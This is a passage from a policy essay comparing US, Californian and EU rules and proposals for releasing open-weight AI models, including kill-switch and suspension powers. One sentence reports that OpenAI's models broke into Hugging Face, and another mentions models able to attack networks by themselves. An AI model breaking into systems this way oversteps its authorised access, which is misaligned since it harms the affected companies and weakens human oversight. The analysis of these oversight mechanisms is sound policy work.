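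Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could switch off. Wiener's amendment had largely dealt with this by the time she wrote. Meta and other companies objected, more convincingly, that a developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do to its model. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have been responsible for the changes it was least able to control. But only the developer could prevent those changes, by not publishing the weights.

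No official could have blocked a release directly. The state's attorney general could have stopped a dangerous activity only with a court order. The August revisions dropped a proposed new agency and barred the attorney general from seeking penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the rules to consider where a model is used, such as in critical infrastructure. His first point is sound, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than none. Rules based on use suit hosted services better than open-weight models, because the developer of an open-weight model does not know where people will use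 it.

### SB 53

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. According to KQED, it requires the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill as an improvement on SB 1047, crediting a state working group that had recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

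SB 53 has no shutdown duty and gives nobody the power to block a release. A developer may publish the weights of a dangerous model as long as it describes its safety work truthfully and follows its own published rules. This avoids giving an official power over releases, but the state might learn of a danger only after the weights are public.

The incident reports are also less useful for open models, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model can report only what others tell it.

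### The Commerce Department's advice in 2024

While California was debating SB 1047, the federal Commerce Department concluded in a July 2024 report that there was no need at that point to restrict the release of powerful models' weights, according to Fortune (2024). It advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict releases only if the risks justified doing so.

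The advice was reasonable for the models of the time, such as Llama 3.1, which Meta had released a week earlier. It does not settle what to do about models that can attack a company's network by themselves. It also assumed that the government would keep monitoring and be able to act before a release. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report.

### The European Union's exemption

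The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is open-source. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about how the model is built and used, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use and licences that require very large users to ask permission, as Meta's Llama licence does.

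The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per token (a word or part of a word) in the training data for each parameter the model uses at once. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, calculations, which is just over the European threshold and far below California's.

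The exemption stops there because it rewards transparency. Publishing weights gives outsiders some of the information that a regulator would get from documentation, but it does not make a dangerous ability safer. Above that threshold, developers of both open and closed models must test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain good security. Securing the weights against theft does little good, however, once anyone can download them.

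The Act's most useful feature for open releases is early notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. According to the preamble, this is especially valuable for models intended for open release, because compliance is harder to secure afterwards.

Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to order them to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Kimi K3 gets no such delay because Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026.

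Recalling an open model would mostly just stop the developer from distributing it. The Commission's guidelines make a company responsible for a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so whoever does it would usually take on none of these duties.

The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

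### Voluntary tests in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August officials told American developers the programme would not include Chinese open-weight models. The framework for the tests had not been published and might stay private. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that open models in general were outside the framework, but that officials might add them later.

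The exemption matters less than it sounds, because taking part is voluntary. The government also needs no permission to test a model that anyone can use. CAISI published its findings on K3 four days before the weights came out.

The government loses the chance to ask for a fix before launch, which matters most when nobody can recall the model. The exemption therefore covers the models for which early testing would be most useful, although the White House had no obvious way to make a Chinese company cooperate.

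A secret and voluntary framework is also hard to hold to account. The order gives officials no power to block a model that fails a test, but they have other powers, as the export-control letter to Anthropic in June showed, so a developer may reasonably wonder how voluntary the tests are. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of the leading American companies signed an accord with Trump in September, which is also voluntary and relies mostly on internal and external auditors.

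### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and it sorts their developers by size:

| Developer | Threshold over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
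| **Large** | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register each year and pay for an annual audit |
| **Very large** | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

The Commerce Department would license these outside organisations, not the models. This differs from the licensing board that Howard feared, because a developer would not need a regulator's approval for each release. But a large developer would have to register before developing or running a covered model.

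The bill treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so it covers open weights. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a model as a service and published the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3, might therefore have to publish a second report. After that, it would have no duty to retrieve or disable copies of the weights.

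The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a test of marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore could not excuse releasing dangerous information on the grounds that an earlier model had already provided it. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, allows each new release to raise the baseline against which later models are judged. The bill is less clear about help with weapons. It counts such help only if it is "not publicly available", but does not specify whether help available from another open model counts as publicly available.

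The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

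The developer could ask for a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under this bill, a similar order could run its full 45 days and lapse without a judge considering the evidence.

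In other ways the bill would restrain the executive more than current law does. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive each order within three days. But an official could still use export controls by citing a different danger, and the June letter contained no explanation of its security concern. The secretary could also apply an order to particular categories of people, so the bill would not rule out another order aimed at foreigners.

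The secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security and would have to consult them, but could ignore their advice. Davidson and colleagues' case for shared control depends on one body being able to refuse the other, which the under secretary could not do.

With open weights, an order has to come before the release. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, and would normally cover fine-tuned versions. It might stop a hosting company that worked with the developer, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. But developers do not have to publish their reports until they release the model. A very large developer's assessors might warn the government in time, but a smaller company such as Moonshot would have no such assessors, so officials might first learn what its model could do when it was released.

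The 10^26 threshold has a similar weakness. The under secretary could raise it but not lower it, so dangerous models would increasingly fall below it as training methods improve.

### Where the bill stands

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would displace closely related state laws, including SB 53 and similar acts in New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Supporters see one national standard as simpler for developers, but it would also remove regulators that could act when the federal government did not.

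The July version is unlikely to become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

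Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and about 290 in the House. Any law will therefore need some Republican votes, and many more if Trump objects.

In September, senators working on a separate bill discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block models and override state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. On 4 December, AP reported that Congress still had no consensus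 on what a final law should include.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that it covers only models that a company hosts, because nobody can build a kill switch into published weights. If Congress regulated only hosted models, developers could avoid some of their duties by publishing a model instead of hosting it, and the law would reward the choice that is harder to reverse.

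### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their frontier models, disclose the results and get independent evaluations. The evaluators would register with the department but not need a licence.

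This addresses one criticism of the FRONTIER Act, because a second, more independent body would have to agree before the government could act. But getting that agreement would take time, and delay matters most for open weights. With K3, a judge would have had the 11 days between launch and publication to hear technical evidence and decide.

Critics think the draft makes the government's task too hard. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects several of their responses. Nathan Calvin writes that officials would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and worries that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least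 demanding audits.

Bullock also gives the best defence of the weaker blocking power, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a stronger power. Anthropic has obvious reason to fear this after its two clashes with the government, but it also has a commercial interest in being hard to stop. In June it had asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported, and had proposed a threshold of 10^25 calculations, the same as Europe's.

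The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that such overrides should be "surgical". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, responded to the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised clearer language on the states' role, including their power to regulate whether a company is able to shut down its models. The draft is still a proposal for discussion.

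### Two plans to encourage open models

Some proposals would use the government to promote American open models. Republican Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department study what holds back their adoption and publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover censorship, data security and possible help with weapons. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, according to his office (*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), and next needs the full committee's approval.

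The bill would put no new duty on developers and would not let anyone block a release. Its public assessments could still help a hospital or a small government that lacks the staff to test a Chinese model itself, but they would come from a department that the bill also directs to help American competitors.

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving leading developers protection from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the developers want protection so that they can work together on security and against distillation. The institute hopes the new models would draw users away from Chinese ones, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year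 to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models.

The trade has an advantage over the FRONTIER Act because the evaluation would happen before the weights were public. It would also give smaller companies and foreign governments a steady supply of models that no one could withdraw. Its weakness is the release schedule, because a developer that needed to release a model to keep its legal protection would want the evaluator to approve it. The institute accepts that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish without revealing too much about trade secrets. The trade would also let the largest developers cooperate more closely, which might strengthen the few companies that critics of closed models already fear.

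### The answers compared

| Law or proposal | What a developer owes for open weights | Who may block a release | What checks that power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Reasonable care before release, including over modified versions | A court, at the attorney general's request | The judge must agree | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| **SB 53** | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Nobody | No such power | In force since January |
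| **EU AI Act** | Copyright policy and data summary; testing and risk reduction if the risk is systemic | The European Commission | The EU's courts | Enforceable since August |
| **June executive order** | Nothing | Nobody | No such power | Voluntary tests leave out open models |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A report at release, then incident reports; more for larger developers | The commerce secretary | Time limits, a hearing and later court review | Trahan is rewriting it |
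| **Anthropic's draft** | Tests, disclosure and independent evaluation | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge must agree first | Anthropic is revising it; nobody has introduced it |
| **Open-Source AI Leadership Act** | Nothing new | Nobody | No such power | Passed a subcommittee in September |
| **Manhattan Institute's trade** | A passed evaluation before each scheduled release | The evaluator, for companies that accept the deal | Companies can decline the deal | A think tank's proposal |

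### Who would do the work

The FRONTIER Act would depend on an office that does not yet exist. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, for licensing assessors and for deciding which changes to a model are substantial. The bill provides no budget for this work. It lets the office charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

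The requirement to hire an assessor would take longer still to apply. Very large developers would have a year to hire one after the department first licensed an organisation able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 August 2027. Even if the department licensed an assessor that day, the developers could wait until late August 2028 to hire one.

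The Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond's think tank, supports the bill partly because it relies on outside specialists, who have more capacity than the government. Relying on them is sensible when the department cannot match AI companies' salaries. But officials who cannot judge a model themselves will struggle to judge an assessor's work. The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits except over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep most of them honest.

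CAISI has some of the necessary skill, as its tests of Chinese models show. But Congress has never formally authorised it, so a future commerce secretary could reorganise or close it. An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have put CAISI in charge of licensing the assessors, a job the FRONTIER Act gives to the under secretary.

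The Commerce Department's record on chips is a reason to be wary of relying on it. Lau and colleagues describe how its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November it restricted exports to Megaspeed. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family affected his decisions. Whatever they find, the FRONTIER Act would give the secretary the power to suspend models while his department also tried to help American AI companies sell more.

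Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a different kind of regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The Straits Times reports that companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Fees from the industry could pay for better staff than a government department can hire. But if the largest closed developers dominated the body, they could set tests that their open competitors could not pass.

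Incident reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Checking whether a developer has described a model's behaviour accurately takes far more expertise than receiving the report. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, but would need technical witnesses to prove the violation.

The European Commission's AI Office is better prepared, with more than 125 staff in 2025 and a panel of independent scientists to advise it. Only some of those staff examine the most capable models, because the office also works on research, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The Act requires a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. But if a Chinese developer refused to pay a fine and had no assets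 or customers in Europe, the Commission would have little to seize, and Europeans could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.
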